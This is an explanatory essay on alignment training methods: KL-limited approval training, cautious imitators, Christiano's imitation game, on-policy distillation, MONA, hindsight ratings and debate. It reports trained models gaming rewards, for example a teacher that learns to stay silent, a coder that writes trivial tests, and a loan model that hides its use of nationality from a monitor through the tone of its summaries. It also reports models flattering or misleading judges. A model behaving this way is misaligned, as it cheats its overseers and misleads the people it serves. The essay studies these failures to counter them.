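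The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it. The result matters for safety only if the highest rewards come from bad behaviour and the agent is capable enough to discover this. The number of bits is also uncertain. If the extra program took 200 bits, the bound would be 139 nats, and a budget of 20 nats might still prevent the switch. But developers who set a penalty per token could easily allow more than 139 nats, because an average of 0.01 nats per token reaches that total in fewer than 14,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total.

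They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with a more familiar distance. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse because under a limit on it, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

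### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a policy for the teacher with reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model wrote the student's lines. For each student reply, the reward was a sentiment program's score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. This is a crude stand-in for the student's approval, and a kind and useful teacher might do reasonably well on it.

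The teacher's base policy was Mixtral. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty because it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total KL budget over a 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

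With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, and the sentiment program scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, staying silent used very little, because a model that predicts text gives a high probability to a pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to force the silence every time, but the teacher used most of it trying.

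The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. It judged the untrained base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat one 82.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 was not a strong judge even in 2024, but a teacher who ignores a student is almost certainly worse than one who answers.

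The agents had probably moved further from human teachers than from the imitator. If teachers stayed silent like this in a share s of real conversations, a policy that always stayed silent would be about ln(1/s) nats from the human data. A distance of 10 nats would mean that teachers did this in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find even that rate implausibly high, since the student in these conversations might say something like "I didn't want to bother you" and get no answer.

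The agents did not return to normal in longer conversations. With the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat ones. This fits the theorem, in which an agent uses part of its budget once to switch to simple behaviour, which then uses little more. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test every step of the argument. Silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies are generally simple. The experiment also used only one base model and one very poor reward.

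### An imitator that asks for help

They propose to fix this by changing the base policy. Their proposal builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure how she would act. The imitator keeps a set of models of her that are still plausible given the data. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

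Suppose three models of the adviser remain plausible:

| Reply to the restaurant letter | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against the plan | 90% | 70% | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| Suggests a smaller investment | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Endorses the plan | 0% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Asks the adviser | | | | | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal confidence in all three models would average their predictions and endorse the plan 7% of the time. Approval training could then amplify those endorsements. The cautious imitator never endorses the plan by itself, because two plausible models predict that the adviser wouldn't, and it asks her in 30% of cases.

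If one of the plausible models is exactly right, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the adviser does. Every ratio π(y)/π_base(y) is then at least as large as the ratio of π(y) to the adviser's own probability, so

KL(π || adviser) ≤ KL(π || cautious imitator)

A developer who keeps the trained policy within 5 nats of this imitator therefore also keeps it within 5 nats of the adviser. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The trained policy must also be able to leave a decision to the adviser, because sometimes no action is within the limit.

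How often the imitator asks depends on a number α, which sets how unlikely a model must become before the imitator drops it. The chance that it ever drops the true model is at most α/w, where w is the weight it gave that model at the start. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator keep more models, so they disagree more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the chances of asking, over all time, is finite, so the chance of asking falls towards zero.

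They also ran a small simulation in which an employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. The imitator considered about half a million models of her and used an α of 10^(−14), so the chance of ever dropping the true one was at most about five in a billion. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needed a restaurant in about three-eighths of those steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests.

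This is far better than the theory guarantees. With the simulation's numbers, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubes to about 10^50. The simulation also had an important simplification, since the employee's true behaviour was one of the half-million possibilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic and that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α.

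Nobody knows how to run the method on a large language model. A developer could train several imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the imitators might miss the same explanation. The method also needs people to stay available to answer questions. Because it keeps the system fairly close to human behaviour, it may give up some of the benefits of superhuman ability. Cohen and colleagues aim for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

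### If the model copies poorly and persuades well

For a model in the awkward cell of Christiano's table, a tight limit on distance from the base policy keeps the imitation poor, and a loose one lets the model exploit its judges. Some limits in between may work, but the developer can't find them from her judges' scores, because those keep rising as the model moves away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues could find where true quality peaked because they used a gold model's scores as the truth. The developer has no such model, so she has to run the earlier check for unsound replies at several distances from the base policy, and repeat it if she changes the training method.

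Keeping the approval-trained model close to the imitator protects clients best against behaviour that the imitator very rarely produces. Manipulation is often not rare. Confident prose, selective evidence and agreement with the reader are common in human writing, so the imitator produces them often, and approval training can amplify them while diverging from the imitator by only a few nats. A limit of 5 nats might prevent advice to forge accounts but allow a letter with flattery in every paragraph. If the imitator copies the adviser poorly, even the protection against rare harms is weaker, because the imitator's mistakes may include harms that the adviser would almost never cause.

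Asking for help is least reliable for the same kind of model. If the model is too weak to represent how the adviser thinks, none of its explanations of her will be exactly right, and the guarantee no longer applies. The explanations may disagree constantly, leaving her to do much of the work, or they may agree on something false. Even when they agree correctly, the result can mislead the client. In the earlier example, the adviser has read the lease and the model hasn't. Every plausible explanation of her may agree that her answer is unpredictable and give each month a probability of 1/12. The minimums then add up to 100%, so the imitator names a month at random without asking her.

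A better base policy helps no matter which limit the developer uses. If she reduces the imitator's rate of forgery advice from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the maximum rate for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. With the original imitator, she could get the same reduction only by raising q to 1, which is pure imitation and loses everything that approval was supposed to add.

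## Giving demonstrations the model is able to copy

One way to improve the base policy is to change what it copies. The adviser in the restaurant example never sends her client a list of questions to ask the friend, so a model that can't analyse the accounts copies her brush-offs or invents an analysis. If she sent such lists, the model could learn to write them. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano turned this idea into a procedure in which the demonstrator looks for a way of doing the task that the model can imitate, and a second AI system shows her how her demonstrations still differ from the model's attempts.

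### A game for three players

Christiano describes the procedure as a game. Hugh, a person, always does the task, but within that limit he tries to make his work look like that of Arthur, the AI system in training. Arthur's only aim is to make its work look like Hugh's. Eva, another AI system, guesses which of them did what. One round goes like this:

1. Hugh and Arthur receive the same letter.
2. Hugh finds out what Eva currently takes as a sign of his work, then writes a reply that helps the client and avoids those signs.
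3. Arthur writes a reply that should pass for Hugh's.
4. Eva compares the replies and guesses which is which. A right guess earns Eva a point and costs Arthur one. A wrong guess does the reverse.
5. All three adjust before the next round.

If Eva is right 80% of the time, it gains 0.6 points per round on average and Arthur loses as much. Once Eva can't tell the replies apart, both average zero.

Suppose Hugh starts by writing analyses of the accounts, while Arthur writes brush-offs. Eva soon learns that analyses come from Hugh. Hugh then switches to lists of questions, and since Arthur doesn't write those yet, Eva learns to attribute them to Hugh as well. Arthur can now gain points by writing lists, which it is able to learn to do. Eventually Eva can only guess who wrote each list, and Arthur is sending clients something useful.

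The game settles when one player is stuck, and the developer hopes that player will be Eva. If Hugh can't do the task in a way that looks like Arthur's work, and Arthur can't imitate Hugh, the game can't teach Arthur this task.

Christiano adapted the game from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another can't distinguish from real data. Unlike that data, which is fixed, Hugh can adjust his demonstrations to suit the learner. For example, the person training the block-stacking robot could have slowed down.

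### What Hugh and Arthur can both do

Christiano's term for what the game can teach is the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. Suppose Eva sorts every method of doing a task into group H, which it attributes to Hugh, and group A, which it attributes to Arthur. The sorting succeeds if Hugh couldn't learn any method in A and Arthur couldn't learn any method in H. The intersection can do the task, relative to Eva, if Eva can't learn a sorting that succeeds.

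Suppose Hugh can answer the letter with an analysis or a list of questions, and Arthur can answer it with a list of questions or a comparison of 500 similar restaurants. Both can write a list whether Eva puts lists in H or A, so she can't sort the answers in a way that separates Hugh from Arthur. Answering the letter is therefore in the intersection. If neither could write lists, Eva could put analyses in H and comparisons in A, and the game would fail. The intersection is larger when Eva is less perceptive, because Hugh's and Arthur's methods can then differ in ways she doesn't notice.

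The intersection of two players' abilities can be much weaker than either player's own. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but using only the methods they share, neither could move at all. Long tasks make this worse, because the players need a shared method at every step. If a financial plan has ten steps, and they have an independent 90% chance of sharing a method for each, they have only about a 35% chance of being able to complete the plan in the same way.

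Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the game with an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. The algorithm alternates between finding a scoring rule that separates an expert's behaviour from every strategy the program has tried so far and using reinforcement learning to find a new strategy that scores like the expert's. The rule is a weighted sum of features, such as the numbers of stars and coins a player collects in a video game. The scoring rule corresponds to Eva, the program to Arthur, and the expert to Hugh, except that the expert's demonstrations never change.

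Abbeel and Ng assumed that the program could maximise any such sum as well as the expert could. Christiano considers a game in which the expert sometimes collects a star but the program can't learn to. Once the program has learned to collect as many coins as the expert, stars are the only remaining difference, so the next rule puts all its weight on them. A program trained on this rule gets no credit for coins, and may end up with very few points even if it could have matched the expert's score.

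Christiano proposes that the expert inspect the rule, see that collecting stars distinguishes him from the program, and stop collecting them, while still scoring as highly as he can. He loses the points from stars, but the program gets a demonstration it can match. Other differences are harder to remove. If people and programs move around the game in different ways, the expert might direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that he supplies the plan and the AI system carries out the movements.

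### Whether the game is safer than approval

Christiano thought the game safer than approval because neither AI system earns reward for the effects of its output on the world. Arthur gains points only when Eva classifies its work as Hugh's, so Hugh does all the planning about how to achieve the task. A letter more flattering than any adviser would write may earn a higher rating under an approval signal, but in the game it should reveal that Arthur wrote it. Hugh is also very unlikely to cause a disaster, so an Eva that can recognise a catastrophic action will attribute it to Arthur, and the developer can block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

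These incentives can continue after training without a person answering every letter. In Christiano's plan, most of Arthur's replies go straight to the client. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before a reply is sent. Hugh then writes his own reply without seeing Arthur's, and Eva compares the two. Arthur chooses every reply as if Eva were going to compare it with Hugh's.

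The argument depends on Christiano's assumption that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. If Eva can't distinguish a real analysis of the accounts from a plausible invention, Arthur can win with inventions, and the developer has only replaced the judge with a classifier that the model can also fool. Eva has some advantages over a hurried judge, since it sees Hugh's reply to the same letter and can improve as Arthur does. But Arthur still has the goal of misleading Eva. One commenter worried that such a system would have an incentive to take over the world and switch Eva off, but withdrew the worry for existing adversarial networks, which don't represent the verdict as depending on the state of the world.

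Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to change his behaviour. He can read the weights if Eva is a linear rule, but not if it is a large neural network. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error, making Eva's model transparent, or training Eva to explain its guesses. Hugh might also use software that starts from his own action and searches for a similar one that fools Eva. Saunders's point about demonstrators who search applies here. If the software finds a letter that looks like Arthur's work but only seems helpful, and Hugh accepts it, Arthur will learn to write more letters like it.

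Even if all this works, Arthur learns to do only what Hugh can do. Any superhuman abilities Arthur has therefore go unused unless Hugh has AI help, and Christiano was less certain that such help would work here than with approval. The same commenter thought the game might combine the worst of imitation and approval, or at least do no better than imitation. That seems too harsh for the awkward case, where ordinary imitation may teach the model only to dodge or make things up. But he was right that the game doesn't raise the limit that imitation sets.

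### Adversarial training with a fixed teacher

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) applied a version of this game to language models, without a cooperative Hugh. It used GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts to train open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A discriminator, in Eva's role, learned to score GPT-5-Chat's replies above the student's, while the student learned to write replies that scored highly. The largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies and 52.1 after adversarial training, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. These scores reflect GPT-4o's judgments, but human raters also mostly preferred the adversarially trained students.

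The experiments support two of Christiano's requirements for Eva. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, with replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps. Christiano had also noted that Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in ability, and a discriminator about twice the student's size gave slightly worse results than one the same size as the student.

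Christiano also warned that Eva shouldn't learn only from Arthur's latest strategy, because the two could then keep cycling through the same strategies. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly keeps earlier comparisons in the discriminator's training, which makes its scores more stable.

In these methods, the teacher does not adapt to the student. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, the teacher's outputs formed several clusters and the student could represent only one. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the student's outputs across all the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated them where the student could match the teacher. This is an improvement if the student can match some of the teacher's good replies, but if it can match only dismissive ones, adversarial training will teach it to be dismissive.

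### Feedback on the learner's own attempts

On-policy distillation, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, shares the game's focus on what the learner actually produces. The student's reward for each token it writes is:

reward = ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would give it 1%, writing that token lowers the student's reward by ln 50, or about 3.9. The average of this reward over the student's attempts is highest when KL(student || teacher) is lowest.

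Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which drew on DAgger, shows how specific this feedback can be. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that they would melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases. The method also takes little compute. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3's developers reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning with 17,920 GPU hours.

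Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. But resembling the teacher does not guarantee success at the task. The block-stacking robot minimised this same divergence by always failing. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that students can exploit the reward through the length of their replies.

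A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help either, as Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. One of their students had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. When they used its earlier version as the teacher, the student lost all those gains. A teacher with 7 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher than the student, reduced its performance to about the same level. The student was learning how these teachers reasoned, whether or not that suited it.

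The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs but hardly changed in failing ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) likewise describes runs in which the loss stops falling while the two models still differ substantially. Li, Zuo and colleagues rescued some failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's replies. This makes the student more like the teacher, whereas Christiano wanted the teacher to change as well.

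### Teachers who adjust

Wei Dai suggested something closer to Christiano's idea, that an amplified overseer simplify her demonstrations as a teacher does for a child. She could make them gradually harder, and when the model stopped learning, go back a step and try another way of improving its performance. This method doesn't require Eva, because the overseer can judge from the model's progress whether a demonstration was too hard.

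Experiments with small models suggest that simpler demonstrations can help. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems as fine-tuning data. One set came from a model that reasons at length and reconsiders its steps, and the other came from a model that writes short solutions. The table gives the average scores of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics tests.

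| Student's parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, so a developer can't choose the right level of difficulty from the parameter count alone. Students can also benefit from some harder material. The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 45.9, when one in five solutions was long. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which even a little long material made small students much worse, so the best mixture may not carry over to other models. In these experiments, the researchers chose among ready-made demonstrations. The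 teachers didn't adjust to the students, and no one like Eva checked whether the students could reproduce the work.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher itself to be easy to follow. They give it both a problem and the solution, and it writes an explanation connecting them. Its reward has two parts:

reward = solution score − λ · surprise

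The solution score rises with the probability the student gives the correct solution after reading the explanation. A teacher could maximise this score by stating the solution. The surprise term prevents that by measuring how far the explanation departs from what the student could have expected from the question alone. Both terms give extra weight to the worst token, so the teacher can't hide one baffling step in a long explanation.

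This worked well with a teacher of only 7 billion parameters. Students of the same size averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science after training on its explanations, compared with 46.6% after training on edited solutions from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. For students with 32 billion parameters, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. Like Hugh, the teacher has to achieve something in a way the learner can follow. But the student didn't change while the teacher was learning, and Cetin and colleagues left joint training for future work. The method also gives up the feature Christiano considered safest, because it rewards the teacher for its effect on a reader. That is probably harmless when the solution is known to be correct, but if the solution were only the teacher's opinion, the reward would favour persuasive explanations of it.

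In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher learns to continue the student's unfinished reasoning to a correct answer. It therefore practises in situations the student gets into, as Wei Dai's teacher would. However, its reward depends only on the final answer, so it has no direct incentive to continue in a way the student could imitate.

The closest relative of Christiano's game comes from robotics. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train a teacher and a student together in simulation. The teacher knows more than the student, such as the exact positions of obstacles that the student can see only through a camera. They train the teacher to maximise

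E[task reward − KL(teacher || student)]

so it loses reward when it acts in ways that the student can't predict from its own observations.

In one task, a maze contains safe cells and lava, which the teacher can tell apart but the student can't. The teacher earns 0.5 points for each new safe cell it visits and 10 for reaching the goal by any route. Suppose the way through has eight safe cells, and at each one the student sees two options that look identical and gives each a probability of 50%. Going through the maze earns the teacher an extra 4 points, but adds a divergence penalty of 8 · ln 2, or about 5.5. The teacher therefore does better by walking around the maze, which the student can copy. In the experiments, the teacher learned to walk around, and its student reached the goal in every test. Students of ordinary teachers couldn't follow them through the maze.

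The method also helped in harder tasks. A simulated drone avoided obstacles in 46% of flights when its teacher had adapted to it, compared with 38% when the teacher had not, and 8% with DAgger. The adapted teacher had learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, so the student could see what was ahead. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, success rose from 61% to 88% because the adapted teachers kept the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

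These results show that a demonstrator can make itself easier to copy and still do its job. But Messikommer and colleagues could calculate the divergence between two networks directly, so they did not need Eva. Their teacher also maximises a task reward that the researchers could write down. Nobody can write down a reward for good advice, so Hugh's judgment has to serve as the reward.

No published experiment seems to have tested all three players together with a person as Hugh, so it is unknown whether people can understand a modern classifier well enough to avoid the signs it detects, and how much worse their work becomes when they try.

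A developer can still use part of the idea without building Eva. Christiano pointed out that researchers already do this informally, by demonstrating tasks that current systems can do, in ways those systems can imitate. For the restaurant letter, the developer could give the advisers only the documents that the model will have. An adviser who hasn't seen the lease will tell the client to check when it ends, and the model can copy that without inventing a date. The client gets less specific advice than she would from someone who had read the lease, so the developer should do this only if she can't give the model the lease.

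## Making approval harder to win by manipulation

A developer who can't get demonstrations that her model is able to copy still has to rely on judges, so she needs to make it harder for the model to win their approval with bad work. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a hypothetical system that carries out most of its actions without asking anyone. An overseer reviews a small share in advance, and the system chooses every action to get the highest rating it could if she reviewed it. But the highest-rated action may be one she misunderstands, or one that comes with an argument that exploits her weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing the proposal might compromise her computer and give the system control of the ratings.

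Christiano gave four reasons for thinking that a developer can manage this danger:

1. The overseer rates actions, not their consequences. The system can still mislead her about an action, but it gains nothing by bringing about some strange state of the world that scores well.
2. Other AI systems of similar ability can help her. They can point out misunderstandings, raise objections or argue for alternative proposals.
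3. Slightly weaker AI systems can look for problems in the rating process before she sees a proposal. This matters most for damage that nobody could undo afterwards, such as a compromised computer.
4. The system's internal steps can also follow her approval, so that it never searches for ways to exploit her.

He couldn't think of a credible scenario in which maximising approval was especially dangerous, though he would have preferred a system that didn't use its ingenuity against its users. Since then, Wen and colleagues' small models have learned to convince hurried judges that wrong answers are correct, so it matters how well these protections work in practice.

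### Judging actions in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task, so a model can accept a lower reward now in order to set up a higher one later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains each action only on

reward = immediate reward + judge's estimate of how much the action will help later

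The judge supplies all the foresight, and the model gets no credit for what actually happens next.

Suppose the advice model first summarises the friend's accounts, then writes a letter that a judge checks only against the summary. An honest summary scores 0.7, and a letter based on it scores 0.5. A rosy summary scores 0.6, but a letter based on it scores 0.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model is trained on the total score, so it learns to write rosy summaries, which lead to a total of 1.5 rather than 1.2. With MONA, the summary step is trained only on the summary's own score, so the model learns to write honest ones.

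Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on hidden tests.

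In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher, although a monitor almost never caught it referring to nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants more gloomily than Welsh ones, and then inferred their nationality from the tone.

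The third task was a small grid game in which a program should push one box into a hole. It could cheat by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a network trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA never cheated and did what the researchers intended 99.9% of the time.

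Checking actual outcomes to improve the judge's estimates can let the model manipulate approval again. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval for the summary. The cheating came back because the tone of the summary influenced the fixed copy too. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the judge, not on its actual results. Even a prediction market could be a risky source of approval. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and might never mention that the model was earning it by cheating.

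A model trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies if the judge can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, they didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating.

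MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a model that maximises this approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert. This is attractive for a model that can't copy the expert, since it only has to find actions she would value. But the judge then has the difficult task of estimating each action's value accurately.

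Heath tested what happens when a learned model replaces the perfect judge in the grid game. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and a program that can't do the task has little chance to cheat at it. It is therefore unclear whether MONA would remain safe with an imperfect judge once the program became competent.

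MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single action. A flattering letter of advice is one action, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem their method can't solve. They advise developers to make each step small enough for the judge to evaluate accurately, but a letter is hard to divide this way.

### Showing judges how advice turns out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give judges the information that MONA withholds. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see:

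1. The customer asks about the products, and the chatbot answers.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A separate model simulates the outcome. The customer might find, for instance, that the television she bought lacks the resolution she needed.
4. She rates the chatbot after learning this.

Under ordinary approval training, the chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer expect too much. Under RLHS, she already knows what she got when she gives the rating, and the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her, so false promises no longer help. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot's claims can't change the simulation's errors. That seems right about false promises, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend products whose results the simulation overestimates.

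A language model played the customer during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained with simulated hindsight. The researchers scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

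| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally straight after the conversation, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

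RLHS bases approval on outcomes and MONA does not, but they don't conflict, because they deal with different kinds of manipulation. The shopping chatbot could mislead the customer only about facts it couldn't change, such as a television's resolution, and the outcome revealed those facts. In the loan task, the outcome depended on a later decision that the model could influence through its summary, so rewarding the outcome rewarded that influence. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the model can affect the result only through the choice it is advising on.

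For the restaurant letter, a developer could show judges how similar investments did over five years. She shouldn't use the client's own rating after five years if the model also writes the client's annual progress reports, because the model could then raise its rating by writing rosy reports. Farquhar and colleagues go further and argue that for future superhuman models it will be safer to rate actions in advance and address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving judges better help.

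The rating scale can also make ratings given in hindsight misleading. Suppose clients who followed a flattering letter later give it 0.9 if the restaurant survives and 0.1 if it fails, while a candid letter gets 0.6 either way. If 30% of the restaurants fail and their owners lose their savings, the flattering letter still wins with an average of 0.66. The judges know exactly what happened, but on a scale that stops at zero they can't show how much worse ruin is than a missed opportunity.

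### Critics and debate

A developer can also give the judge an AI system that looks for faults in the model's work. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. In the format this paper tests, the critic may agree with the solution, so it doesn't have to invent a flaw in good work.

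In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and the judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary approval training, where the judge hears only from the model she is rating.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges either accepted the scientific mainstream or were sceptical of it. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The advantage of debate was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

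A larger study found a similar difference on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again made no clear difference. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Developers who replace human judges with models to save money can't assume that debate will make the models' judgments more accurate.

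Whether an accuracy of 57.6% is high enough for training depends on how the judges' errors are spread across questions. Suppose judges have a 57.6% chance of being right on every question. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the right answer a reward about 0.31 higher than the wrong one. With an optimisation strength of β = 10, training on that reward takes a model from being right half the time to being right 96% of the time. Now suppose judges are right 80% of the time on 55 questions out of 100 and 30% of the time on the other 45. Their average accuracy is almost the same, but the same training makes the model right on the 55 questions and wrong on nearly all the others. A developer should therefore find out on what share of questions judges tend to pick the wrong answer.

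Hubinger's objection to debate suggests this could happen often. A false claim may be easier to argue for than a true one because it offers fewer points to attack or has more rhetorical force. He also pointed out that nobody knows what perfect play in a debate would look like, which makes it hard to say whether training towards it is safe.

Some of the evidence supports him. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a debate before deciding. When the panel's members were alike, outnumbered judges were more likely to give in if they were right than if they were wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Human panels also did better by voting than a single judge did, with weighted votes raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A developer who can afford several judges should probably choose people who differ from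 one another and have them vote.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines debates in which one side exploits a bias, for instance by being verbose. Judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments sided with that debater in 119 of 188 cases, or 63%. Those who did look for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, which is encouraging but too few to rely on. Judges who alluded to the bias chose the debater exploiting it about as often as those who didn't, so alluding to it didn't seem to help. These results suggest training judges to check whether arguments are consistent instead of warning them about particular tricks. Limiting length is also a sensible precaution, since the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost their lead over coached debaters when the AIs had to write less.

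Other simple aids have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people evaluated a model they knew was usually right. The aids made no difference overall, though seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. When participants researched a question online, they became more confident in the model's answer even if it was false. The paper also reanalyses an earlier, more hopeful study and finds that its judges probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. This advantage will shrink as models gain more knowledge.

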